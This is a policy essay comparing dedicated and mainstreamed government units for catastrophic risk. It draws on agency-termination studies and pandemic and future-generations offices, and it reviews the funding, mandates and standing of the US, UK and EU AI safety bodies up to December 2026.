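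In its January 2025 response, the government agreed that the Cabinet Office should play a stronger part in whole-system emergencies and that the country should hold regular pandemic exercises. It kept lead departments because, it said, they have the expertise, working relationships and practical means to respond. That is essentially the first premise of the argument for mainstreaming, and it is a fair answer to anyone who wants the centre to do everything. But the government didn't explain how a lead department would get other ministries to prepare, which was the Inquiry's main complaint.

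A serious AI incident could easily be a whole-system emergency. The Cabinet Office warned in October 2026 that one involving AI agents could unfold faster and more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. Narayan told Parliament that the government was planning its response with the National Cyber Security Centre, the culture and media department and the UK institute. He did not say which of them would be in charge during an incident.

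## How dedicated units lose funding, allies and sometimes their existence

The Covid-19 Inquiry's findings might suggest giving a catastrophic risk to a body that does nothing else. The US government did this twice for pandemics. The first body lost its separate existence after two years, and the second had lost all its staff within three. Critics of ring-fencing would expect this:

1. A separate budget line is easy to cut, because no other programme depends on the money.
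2. A separate unit is easy to leave out of decisions, because other officials can do their own work without it.
3. A narrow mandate has few defenders when a government wants to save money or change course.
4. A government can therefore end its work on a ring-fenced goal by acting against one small body.

Shared duties can also fade, so the vulnerability of dedicated units counts against ring-fencing only if shared duties last longer or achieve more while they last.

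### How often governments end agencies

Government agencies are less permanent than political scientists once thought. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 of 421 US agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973 had ended. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, pointed out that this sample missed every agency that began after 1923 and ended before 1973. Lewis listed 426 federal agencies that began between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended by the end of 1997. He gives the share as 62%, but his counts give 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. His data cover 6,550 agency-years, so about 4% of the agencies ended each year. At a constant rate, about a third would end within ten years.

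Many of these endings were reorganisations. Lewis counted an agency as ended if its name, location and functions all changed, even if its staff and some of its work carried on. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, but created a new board to take over its remaining work. A change of name alone didn't count, so the US centre, now on its third name, would still count as surviving. The 59% therefore overstates how often the work stopped. It may understate the risk to bodies like AI safety institutes, because Lewis left out advisory bodies, research institutions and small offices.

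*Credibility and agency termination under parliamentarism*, by Greasley and Hanretty, studied 723 British arm's-length bodies between 1985 and 2008 and found that those that ended had a median age of ten years. *The Politics of Agency Death*, by James, Petrovsky and colleagues, covered a different British group, the executive agencies that deliver services for ministers. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, by Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), followed 63 US bodies from President Franklin Roosevelt's first term, 16 of which still existed in 2007. A Democratic president and Congress had ended 83% of the others, so an agency can be ended by the party that created it as well as by its opponents.

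These studies also compared the agencies that survived with those that didn't:

| Feature | Effect on survival |
|---|---|
| Creation by law | About half the risk of ending, compared with agencies that began by executive action (Lewis) |
| Distance from the president, with fixed terms for its leaders | Lower risk (Lewis's later work, as Boin and colleagues summarise it) |
| Regulatory task | Lower risk than bodies that represent interest groups (Greasley and Hanretty) |
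| Purely advisory role | Higher risk than bodies with executive functions (Greasley and Hanretty) |
| President from the other party | Risk about 67% higher (Lewis) |
| Minister who inherited the agency | Higher risk, especially if the media pay attention to it (James and colleagues) |
| Meeting its performance targets | No protection (James and colleagues) |
| Own line in the budget | No clear difference (Lewis) |
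| Less dependence on money that politicians vote | Some protection (James and colleagues) |

Lewis's findings give little support to the claim that a separate budget line is easy to cut. Agencies with their own line were slightly less likely to end, although the difference was small enough to be chance. Lewis used the line as a rough sign of an agency's size, and he recorded only endings, so he might have missed deep cuts that agencies survived. The finding on financial autonomy suggests instead that money is easy to cut when politicians decide on it every year, whether it comes from the unit's own line or from a share of a ministry's general budget.

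Creation by law is the best-supported protection for a unit, though part of its effect may come from legislators passing laws for the agencies they care about most. Boin and colleagues found that bodies set up by executive or departmental order lasted 8.5 years on average, compared with 31.3 for the rest, but only eight bodies were set up by such orders. They also found that the effects of such design features changed over an agency's life.

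Protecting agencies from politicians also weakens democratic control. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, warned that if the agencies most immune to presidential direction are also the ones that persist, presidents could lose the ability to manage the executive branch. An AI institute that no government could close would stay open even when a government had good reasons to close it.

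### The White House pandemic offices

After the Ebola epidemic of 2014, the Obama White House set up a directorate for global health security and biodefence in the National Security Council (NSC), the staff that coordinates security policy for the president. In *I ran the White House pandemic office. Trump closed it* (The Washington Post, 2020), its first head, Beth Cameron, compared it to a smoke alarm. Her team watched outbreaks such as a deadly strain of influenza in China and yellow fever in Angola, and pressed other departments to prepare. It reported to a senior response coordinator and to the president's national security and homeland security advisers, so it had the access that critics expect dedicated units to lack.

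The directorate survived into Donald Trump's presidency. In May 2018, after John Bolton became national security adviser, the NSC merged it with two others. Cameron wrote in March 2020 that this had contributed to the slow response to Covid-19. In her view, a White House directorate would have pushed several agencies to expand testing and avoid shortages of protective equipment. She conceded that nobody could assess the full impact, and that biological experts remained in the White House.

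Tim Morrison, who ran the merged directorate for a year, replied in the same newspaper with *No, the White House didn't 'dissolve' its pandemic response office* (Morrison, 2020). He explained that the NSC had combined its teams for arms control, terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, and biodefence because their work obviously overlapped. The council's staff had quadrupled to nearly 400 between the Clinton years and Obama's second term, and members of the Obama administration had agreed that it was too large. Morrison argued that the merger made the team stronger because experts in related fields could work together. He cited its national biodefence strategy and its coordination of the US response to Ebola in Congo. He added that later cuts at the council had spared the biodefence staff.

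Each was defending their own office, and both accounts can be largely true. The experts mostly kept working, but pandemic preparedness no longer had a senior official responsible for it alone. CNN (2020) reported that an official with a similar remit had less authority than Cameron's successor, Rear Admiral Tim Ziemer, had held before he left. Of the five parts of a ring-fence, the merger removed the separate unit and reporting line but left much of the staff. It is impossible to know how much difference this made in 2020, because the people who failed to expand testing worked in agencies that the directorate could have prompted but not commanded.

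President Joe Biden re-established the directorate, according to Briefly's *How Trump Threw Out the Pandemic Playbook*. Congress then created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy by law in 2022, so no president could abolish it just by rearranging White House staff. It had 15 employees at its peak in 2024, and their work included a playbook for responding to outbreaks.

By mid-2025 the office was empty, although Congress had not repealed the law. The Texas television station KVIA reported that Congress had funded the government through stopgap measures since 2022 and had therefore never appropriated money for the office. Other agencies lent the office its staff and kept paying them, but nearly all of them had left by the early months of Trump's second term. On his first day back, Trump gave the office's director a seat on the NSC, but the seat stayed empty. Gerald Parker,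 whom several news outlets named as the new director, took a biosecurity post on the NSC staff instead, according to Think Global Health. He resigned in July 2025, which left that team with no staff.

A year later the White House put one official in charge, Sara Brenner, on loan from the health department. In NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, former officials called this a start but far from enough. The White House replied that three of its policy councils were handling preparedness together, in partnership with the agencies, which is a form of mainstreaming. A missed deadline counts against that reply. In 2025 Trump ordered new rules within 180 days for research that could make pathogens more dangerous, and they were still unfinished a year later. A former official blamed constant turnover among the staff who worked on them, but that official was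 anonymous, and rules on a contested subject often run late for other reasons.

The pandemic office runs against the usual complaint about ring-fenced money, because it was easy to empty partly for lack of its own budget. If it had had an appropriation and permanent staff, the administration would have had to dismiss people or refuse to spend money that Congress had approved, and either would have risked a political fight. Creating an agency by law protects its formal existence better than its work. Lewis's data miss this kind of loss, because they would count the emptied office as a survivor.

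### Watchdogs for sustainability and future generations

Britain's Sustainable Development Commission is the clearest case of a government closing a unit in the name of mainstreaming. A Labour government set it up in 2000 to advise ministers, and it later reported on departments' performance as well. In July 2010, two months after a Conservative-led coalition took office, the environment secretary, Caroline Spelman, announced that its funding would end. She argued that sustainability should be part of every department's work, overseen by her own department and a parliamentary committee. The commission replied that its advice on cutting energy use and waste had saved departments far more than the commission cost to run. It closed in March 2011.

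No law established the commission, so ministers could close it without a vote in Parliament. The Climate Change Committee, an advisory body that Parliament created by law in 2008, survived the same round of closures. This one comparison is consistent with Lewis's finding but is weak evidence for it.

The government published a plan for mainstreaming sustainable development in 2011. Six years later the House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee complained that nobody at the top of government was speaking for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. The committee's role is to scrutinise government, and it might have made the same complaint if the commission had stayed open. But the closure removed the body that had been checking departments full-time, just as they took on full responsibility for sustainable development.

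In 2001 Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a small Commission for Future Generations under a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham. He could demand information from public bodies and ask for time to prepare an opinion on a bill, which in practice let him delay legislation and made him hard to leave out of decisions. Members of the Knesset came to resent the interference and the cost. They appointed no successor when his term ended in 2006 and abolished the post by law in 2010.

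Hungary's parliament elected Sándor Fülöp as ombudsman for future generations in 2008. He had a staff of lawyers and scientists, and he could investigate complaints and challenge projects that threatened the environment. In January 2012, a new constitution replaced the country's separate ombudsmen with a single one. The ombudsman for future generations became a deputy with fewer staff, who has to ask the chief ombudsman to open an investigation. The constitution still includes the goal of protecting future generations, but the post has lost its own reporting line and most of its independent powers.

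A dedicated unit with no power to obstruct anyone risks being ignored by other officials, as critics of ring-fencing say. Giving it that power creates another risk, because the people it obstructs then have a reason to get rid of it. The offices for future generations in Israel and Hungary were hard to ignore, and politicians removed or demoted them within a few years. A unit like this needs allies strong enough to protect it, and they are especially hard to find for future generations, because the people who benefit don't exist yet. Catastrophic AI risk threatens people who are alive and can vote, so an AI unit might find more defenders.

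### Who defends a unit

The best research on allies concerns women's policy agencies, the ministries, offices and commissions that governments set up to improve women's status. Dorothy McBride and Amy Mazur, who first compared them across countries in 1995, concluded that the most influential agencies were in countries where feminists pressed the government both from outside, through radical protest, and from inside, through unions and political parties.

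*The Politics of State Feminism* (2010), a later study by McBride, Mazur and a network of colleagues, traced about 130 policy debates in 13 Western democracies, on subjects such as abortion, prostitution, job training and political representation. It examined whether each outcome matched what the women's movement wanted and what part the agency had played. It classed agencies as insiders if they took up the movement's aims and shaped the debate around them, as marginal if they took up the aims without shaping the debate, and as symbolic if they did neither.

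Agencies and movements were often allies, and this often helped the movement get a response from the state, but movements also won without an agency's help. The research can't fully separate the influence of agencies from that of movements, since a strong movement may both win policy debates and push a government into creating a strong agency. Still, it casts doubt on the idea that good organisational design can substitute for outside support.

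Groups that already campaign about AI are the most obvious allies for a unit working on catastrophic AI risk, but many of them care most about present harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Some regard talk of human extinction as a distraction from those harms. If they are right, the unit would be competing with these groups for public concern.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real news headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that only the content would differ between groups. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others five about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Depending on the experiment, everyone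 then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent drop in concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, the headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms. In the second, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference of borderline statistical significance after correction for testing many hypotheses. There was no such difference in the third experiment, which was larger.

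This is decent evidence that ordinary people can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about governments, because participants read a handful of headlines once, answered straight away, and didn't have to divide a budget, as a minister with one budget for AI does. Money for testing whether models can help build weapons might still come at the expense of work on biased hiring software, even if voters care about both.

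The experiments also suggest why a narrow mandate has few defenders. In every group, participants thought immediate harms much more likely than existential ones. A unit could attract more support by taking on fraud or child safety as well, but the multitask problem would then arise inside the unit.

UNAIDS, the UN's programme on HIV and AIDS, has unusually committed allies. It coordinates the HIV work of ten UN agencies and the World Bank, and representatives of non-governmental organisations sit on its board. In September 2025 António Guterres proposed closing it by the end of 2026 as part of UN80, a savings programme that would also merge UN Women with another agency. On 26 October 2026 the board voted to keep it, unanimously according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

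In Cullinan (2026), *UNAIDS Board Rejects 'Sunsetting', Opting Instead For Transformation*, the programme's director, Winnie Byanyima, thanks the affected countries, donors and activists who "stood firm". She had good reason to be generous to her supporters, and the board may also have doubted that the programme could close safely in a few months. Still, unlike the Sustainable Development Commission and the Israeli office, UNAIDS had a large group of living people whose health depends on the HIV response, and organisations that speak for them.

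The vote saved UNAIDS, but the organization had already cut its staff from 608 to 294, only 19 of whom work at its Geneva headquarters. A working group's plan would turn what remains into a hub for leadership and advocacy, coordination, data and accountability, and support for communities. The ten agencies and the World Bank would do the technical work, and national institutions would gradually take over UNAIDS's functions in individual countries. UNAIDS would thus keep a dedicated unit but mainstream much of its former work.

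The board still needs a costed plan for this. Byanyima's term ends in December, so an interim director will have to manage the change. In November, health ministers from southern Africa warned that disruptive reform could jeopardise the goal of ending AIDS by 2030 (UNAIDS, 2026).

### Whether abolition is easier to fight than evaporation

Supporters of ring-fencing can accept that governments close dedicated units and still prefer having them, because a closure is public and people can object and try to reverse it. Nobody announces it when a shared duty lapses. Almost nobody knew that Norad's gender action plan had lapsed, so no campaign could have saved it.

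The UNAIDS vote is good evidence for this view, and so is the history of Britain's Food Standards Agency, which Greasley and Hanretty describe. A Labour government created the agency in 2000 to restore trust after a series of food scares. After the 2010 election, press reports suggested that the coalition was considering abolishing it, but ministers kept the agency and took away only its responsibility for food labelling and for checking that food matched its label. When horse meat turned up in ready meals sold as beef, the National Audit Office and the chair of a parliamentary committee both linked the scandal to that change, which they could do because the government had made a visible decision on a known date.

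The horse meat case is a limited model for AI because the evidence came from a scandal. A country can recover from mislabelled meat and then restore the agency's powers. The defenders of a unit that exists to prevent mass death have to win their argument before a catastrophe, when they can only point to a risk.

Governments can also disable a unit without abolishing it. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) argued that politicians have reason to avoid ending an agency because the decision is irreversible and a replacement is expensive. That gives a politician who dislikes an agency a reason to deprive it of resources instead. The pandemic office lost its staff without being abolished, the Knesset left its commissioner's post vacant for four years before removing it from the law, and UNAIDS lost over half its staff before the board voted to save it.

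Dedicated units can disappear too, but outsiders find out sooner and with less effort. A reporter could establish that the pandemic office had gone from 15 people to none by asking a few former employees. To learn that gender equality had faded at the aid agencies, evaluators had to interview staff, read project files and visit country offices, often a decade after the policy began.

Publicising the loss of a unit doesn't guarantee its return. Former officials and journalists drew attention to the empty pandemic office in 2025, and an act of Congress supported their case, but a year later it had one employee. Experts called for the return of the NSC directorate as soon as it disappeared in 2018, but it came back only after a pandemic and a change of president. Publicity seems to have helped most where organised people stood to lose something immediately, as with HIV.

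Lists of closed units can also make ring-fencing look worse than it is, because the record of failed shared duties is far less complete. Researchers can count abolished agencies from official manuals, but they learn that a shared policy has faded only when someone pays for an evaluation. On the rough figures available, about 4% of US agencies ended each year, while gender policies without budgets or senior specialists often faded within about five years. The comparison is crude, because a surviving agency may be doing very little. But even if a fair number of the surviving agencies Lewis counted were as empty as the pandemic office, dedicated units would probably still have outlasted shared duties of that kind.

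## The AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and the EU

Judging by the record of older agencies, a unit created by a minister's decision is easier to abolish than one created by a legislature. Britain and the United States launched their AI safety institutes by executive decision, within days of each other, in November 2023. The European Commission set up its AI Office the following January. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, then gave the office duties and the powers to carry them out. All three bodies still exist as of December 2026, but in very different condition.

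| Part | US centre | UK institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Small team in a standards agency, under an acting director | Over 100 technical staff at the centre of government | One safety unit among several, in an office of more than 125 people |
| Mandate | Set by the executive; no power over companies | Set by ministers; no power over companies | Set by law, with power to demand information and seek fines |
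| Money | Up to $10 million a year | About eight times as much, with £120 million more announced in October | Part of the Commission's general budget |
| Reporting line | To the Commerce Secretary through the standards agency; informally to a White House office | To ministers who serve the Prime Minister | To the Commission, through its digital policy department |
| Duty to publish | None in law; its reports stopped in 2026 | None in law, but it publishes often | Must publish a list of the riskiest models, but not its test results |

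None of the three institutes belongs to an organisation whose main job is safety. The Commerce Department exists to help American business, the British Cabinet Office leads the adoption of AI across the Civil Service, and the AI Office itself runs programmes to get European companies to use more AI. Carrigan's comparison of US agencies suggests that combining promotion with safety is a handicap. For bodies that test models but can't restrain anyone, the conflict is most likely to affect what they are free to publish.

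### The US centre

President Joe Biden's administration put the US AI Safety Institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025, under President Donald Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following an order from Trump that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch, as described in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

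The first name change did less damage than its critics might have expected. A year after "safety" disappeared from the name, the centre's researchers were still testing Anthropic's safeguards. The more serious losses came in 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reported that the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also been the centre's acting director, so the person who represents the centre must also weigh its needs against those of the rest of the agency.

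The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. This is a serious loss because the centre has no power to order anything. Published findings can influence companies, other departments and Congress even if the centre's superiors would rather ignore them, but without them the centre can influence only the people it briefs in private.

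Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, say the government recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings on topics like cyber-security and biological weapons to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

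Both could turn out to be right. Isolation was a danger for a tiny team inside a standards agency, and a White House that listened to the team could get other departments to act. But an informal line is the weakest way to get this access. The White House can drop it without telling anyone, just as it left the pandemic office's seat on the National Security Council empty, and the centre gets no written right to be heard in return. Because the centre no longer publishes its results, outsiders also can't compare them with what officials announce, and would have to rely on leaks to learn whether the findings had been softened.

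The White House has meanwhile been setting up other AI bodies. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members of the new group, which the director of national intelligence leads. A technical team that worked for such a group would reach more senior officials than most institutes do. But the group also has a promotional purpose, since the White House describes its aim as continued American leadership in AI.

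The centre's role in overseeing companies is also unclear. In September Trump asked the leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and by early November his administration had not explained how it would monitor them. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These auditors could do some of the checking that a public institute would otherwise do, but the companies will choose and pay them.

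### The centre's budget and the bill to put it into law

Congress has ring-fenced AI research at NIST, but not the centre's $10 million a year. Federal Budget IQ, which follows US spending bills, quotes the statement that accompanied the 2026 funding law. The statement directs "no less than" $55 million to NIST's research on AI and measurement, and "up to" $10 million to expanding that work through the centre. NIST could give the centre $4 million, spend the rest on other AI research and still follow the text.

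A bill in the House of Representatives would give the centre a legal basis. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, said the sum was too little for the centre's responsibilities. He proposed amendments to raise it to $100 million a year and to lift a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew both, conceding that nobody yet knew how much money the centre needed.

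The unanimous vote shows that the centre has support in both parties, and OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. But a committee vote is an early step, and Obernolte is also working with the Democrat Lori Trahan on a draft that combines a legal basis for the centre with a ban on many state AI laws. If Congress took that route, people who wanted the centre but opposed overriding the states would have to accept both or reject both, and the dispute over state laws could easily stall the centre's legal basis.

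Even if the law passed, appropriators would still decide each year how much money the AI centre received, because an authorisation allows Congress to spend money but does not provide it. The White House pandemic office had a legal basis but no appropriation, while the centre has so far been funded without a legal basis. The centre would need both to be better protected than the pandemic office was. It would probably also need a duty to publish, since neither money nor a statute alone would have kept its reports coming.

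Funding for 2027 was still unsettled in early December. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill provides $81.1 billion for commerce, justice and science, and the committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the research fields that the committee supports at NIST and two other science agencies. The committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, highlights $414.2 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. That is about forty times what the centre receives. Most of the bureau's money has nothing to do with AI, because it controls exports of every kind, but senators are clearly more willing to fund an office that can prohibit things than one that does research.

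A summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats puts the House figure for NIST's research at $725 million, and the centre's share is equal to a little over 1% of that. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, the stopgap law now funding the government expires on 11 December, and the sums and the conditions attached to them are still under negotiation.

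### The UK institute's narrower scope

Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce on advanced AI that the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak set up in 2023. Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and start a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

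Groups that work on fairness and rights objected. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how AI affects society, was worried that ministers had explicitly removed bias from the scope of the government's AI institute. It objected partly because the government had not explained which other body would study the harms of biased software, which can, for instance, wrongly flag large numbers of people for benefit fraud.

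Ministers had a reasonable case for the change. An institute with about a hundred technical staff can't study everything, and Britain already had regulators for data protection and equality but nobody else to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The government kept the ring-fence for the rarest and worst harms and left the more common ones to existing bodies, which fits the multitask argument. The change also lost the institute some possible allies, and the objection about bias is fair, because the regulators got no matching increase in money or duties when the change was announced.

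The British institute kept working on loss of control under its new name. In July 2025 it and its partners launched a £15 million fund for research into keeping advanced AI systems under human control. The change of name was a poor guide to what would follow, since the British and American bodies both dropped the word "safety" within four months of each other but only the American one went on to lose its leaders and its publications.

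The narrower institute gained support over the next two years, contrary to what critics of ring-fencing would have expected. The AI incidents of 2026 probably did more for its standing than its choice of scope, but the narrower scope also brought it closer to the Home Office and the security agencies, which are strong allies in Whitehall.

### The abolition of its host department

The institute faced its greatest test as an organisation in July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and abolished its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Sunak had created the department less than three and a half years earlier, ring-fencing a whole field of policy. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, explained that it was meant to represent science and technology in Cabinet without filtering them through another department's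 priorities.

The government gave a standard mainstreaming argument for ending the department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet published on 22 July, stated that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" but the foundation of all industry, culture and public services. The department's work would therefore move to wherever it could have the most direct effect.

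In September ministers explained who had received what, in a letter reported by Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*. AI went to at least four places:

| Work on AI | New home |
|---|---|
| The UK institute; use of AI in the Civil Service | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which includes core Cabinet Office functions |
| Overall strategy | AI Taskforce, in the same office |
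| Growth, investment and infrastructure | Business department |
| Cyber-security and oversight of the technology sector | Culture and media department |
| The AI Economics Institute | Shared between the Prime Minister's office and the Treasury |

Narayan, the AI minister, works for both the Prime Minister's office and the business department. Ball questioned how much of the work he would oversee day to day, and warned that Burnham may have spread AI policy too thinly for anyone to grasp. The change also caused ordinary disruption. One consultant told Ball in July that he had given up on getting any work done until September at the earliest. Nearly two months after the announcement, ministers admitted that a few policy areas had still not been assigned to a department and that some staff didn't know where they would work.

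The old department had problems before Burnham reorganised it. Ball quotes Gavin Freeguard, a specialist in how government works, who listed its low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress. If a ring-fence protects a badly run organisation, reorganising may be worth losing a few months.

Unusually, the British government dispersed the policy work around the UK institute but kept the institute whole and moved it closer to the Prime Minister. Some evidence suggests that being close to the centre of government helps. In Ball's account, the Government Digital Service, which modernised public services online from 2011, succeeded early on because the Cabinet Office backed it and could pressure reluctant departments. In July the digital service moved away from the centre, to the culture department, which has traditionally had little political influence. Comparing the two bodies in a few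 years could be instructive, but their work is so different that it would be hard to attribute any difference in their success to location alone.

The move also made the institute more dependent on one person's interest. A body in the Prime Minister's office can be ignored only if he allows it, but it has no other minister to defend it if he loses patience. The first personnel changes showed how much depends on individuals. Jade Leung had been both the Prime Minister's adviser on AI and the institute's chief technology officer. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced on 23 September that she would leave both full-time roles at the end of the month for personal reasons. She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship in the United States. She still links the two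 bodies, but the government had not yet named a new prime ministerial adviser.

One drawback of the move is that the Cabinet Office now leads on the use of AI across the Civil Service. If the institute found a serious flaw in a model that the government was about to give to hundreds of thousands of officials, the news would embarrass the Cabinet Office. The old department had a similar conflict because it also promoted the technology industry, so Burnham's changes did not solve the problem.

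### More money and a letter to the Prime Minister

In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute to test AI systems, do research and develop technical standards. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted this to $161 million, about sixteen times the US centre's annual allocation. The Treasury gave only a total, so it's unclear how much the institute's yearly budget will rise.

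The same package shows how ministers divide money between the institute and everyone else. Its four main items on AI security add up to £415 million:

- £165 million for biosecurity, including £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab;
- £120 million for the UK institute;
- £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in the computer systems of critical infrastructure;
- £60 million for other cyber defences.

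Less than a third of the money therefore goes to the institute, and most of the rest pays for defences against misuse. Testing for loss of control has to share the £120 million with the institute's other work. The Biosecurity Lab will also receive up to £200 million in credits to use models from OpenAI and Anthropic, twice its public funding. This may be a sensible way to get access to the best models, but it also gives the two companies a good deal of influence over what the lab can afford to do, and a public budget is supposed to prevent that kind of dependence.

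On 29 November the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

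Burnham read from the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day, and his office published it that afternoon. One of the MPs posted the exchange (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham set out four principles: human control at every level, transparency from developers, independent verification, and using AI for good. He wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a compact on AI. He also praised Sunak, a political opponent, for founding the institute.

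This is about the best evidence one could expect that a dedicated unit can be heard. Few small research bodies have had a head of government quote them in Parliament within a day, and the isolated women's offices of the 1980s never had a comparable response. But Burnham was already receptive. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, a day before the date on the letter. He also told MPs that people in the AI companies had urged him to intervene. The letter may have strengthened a statement he was going to make anyway.

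It is too early to tell whether the letter will change any department's decisions. The principle of independent verification would matter most for the institute, because Burnham suggested that experts might work inside the AI companies to check how they manage risks. The institute currently has no legal power to insist on that. The cyber-security bill would give inspection powers to ministers, who would decide whether the institute used them.

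Araujo and colleagues saw advantages in giving institutes no regulatory powers. But the UK institute's position is becoming awkward. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) described the institute as treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. If its directors are right that safety techniques may not keep up, the institute will most need a company's goodwill when that company has the strongest commercial reasons to withhold it.

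The institute's existence also depends on ministers. Kyle promised in late 2024 to make it an independent, arm's-length body, but Burnham was able to move it in a reorganisation in July. A prime minister who disliked its findings could move it again, or merge it with a team that does other work.

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission set up its AI Office inside its digital policy department. The office's safety unit is alongside units for regulation, innovation, and research in AI and robotics. By 2025 the office had more than 125 staff, about as many as the UK institute, but many of them are lawyers, policy officials and managers of funding programmes, and far fewer can test an advanced model. The office has tried to fill this gap with contractors, and in 2025 it advertised about €9 million of work for outside experts to help it assess risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks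 and loss of control.

Unlike the British and American institutes, the EU's AI Office has a law to enforce. The AI Act covers general-purpose models, meaning those that can do many kinds of task. It places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These developers must test their models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the office.

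The Act lets the Commission act in steps:

1. It can demand documents and other information from a developer.
2. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model.
3. It can ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

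A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. A panel of independent scientists can send the office a formal alert about a model, so people outside the office can also start an inquiry.

The Act's definition of systemic risk is broad enough to include harm to public health or fundamental rights. A code of practice from July 2025 made the duties more specific by naming four risks that developers must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Most leading developers signed the code, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that they do.

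These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026, so by early December the office had held them for only four months. Its first steps under the Act are requests for information and private discussions with companies, which can change a company's behaviour without anyone outside noticing. Fines take longer. Under its law on online platforms, the Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and issued the first fine in December 2025. A few months without a fine would therefore be little evidence of how vigorous the office is. Developers of models that were already on sale before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

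When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, it got what it wanted the same night, but on disputed legal authority. The EU's procedure has clear legal authority and gives companies a right to reply, but it would probably take far longer to reach the same result. The American approach is better in an emergency, provided the officials are right. For routine checks of dozens of models, companies and the public have more reason to trust the European one.

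The law has limits that extra staff wouldn't remove. It does not cover military or national security uses. It also applies mainly once a company puts a model on the European market, so a developer can avoid much of it by keeping its most dangerous model in-house or not selling it in Europe. The directors of the UK institute worried most about companies using AI to build better AI, and much of that happens inside laboratories in California before any model is sold.

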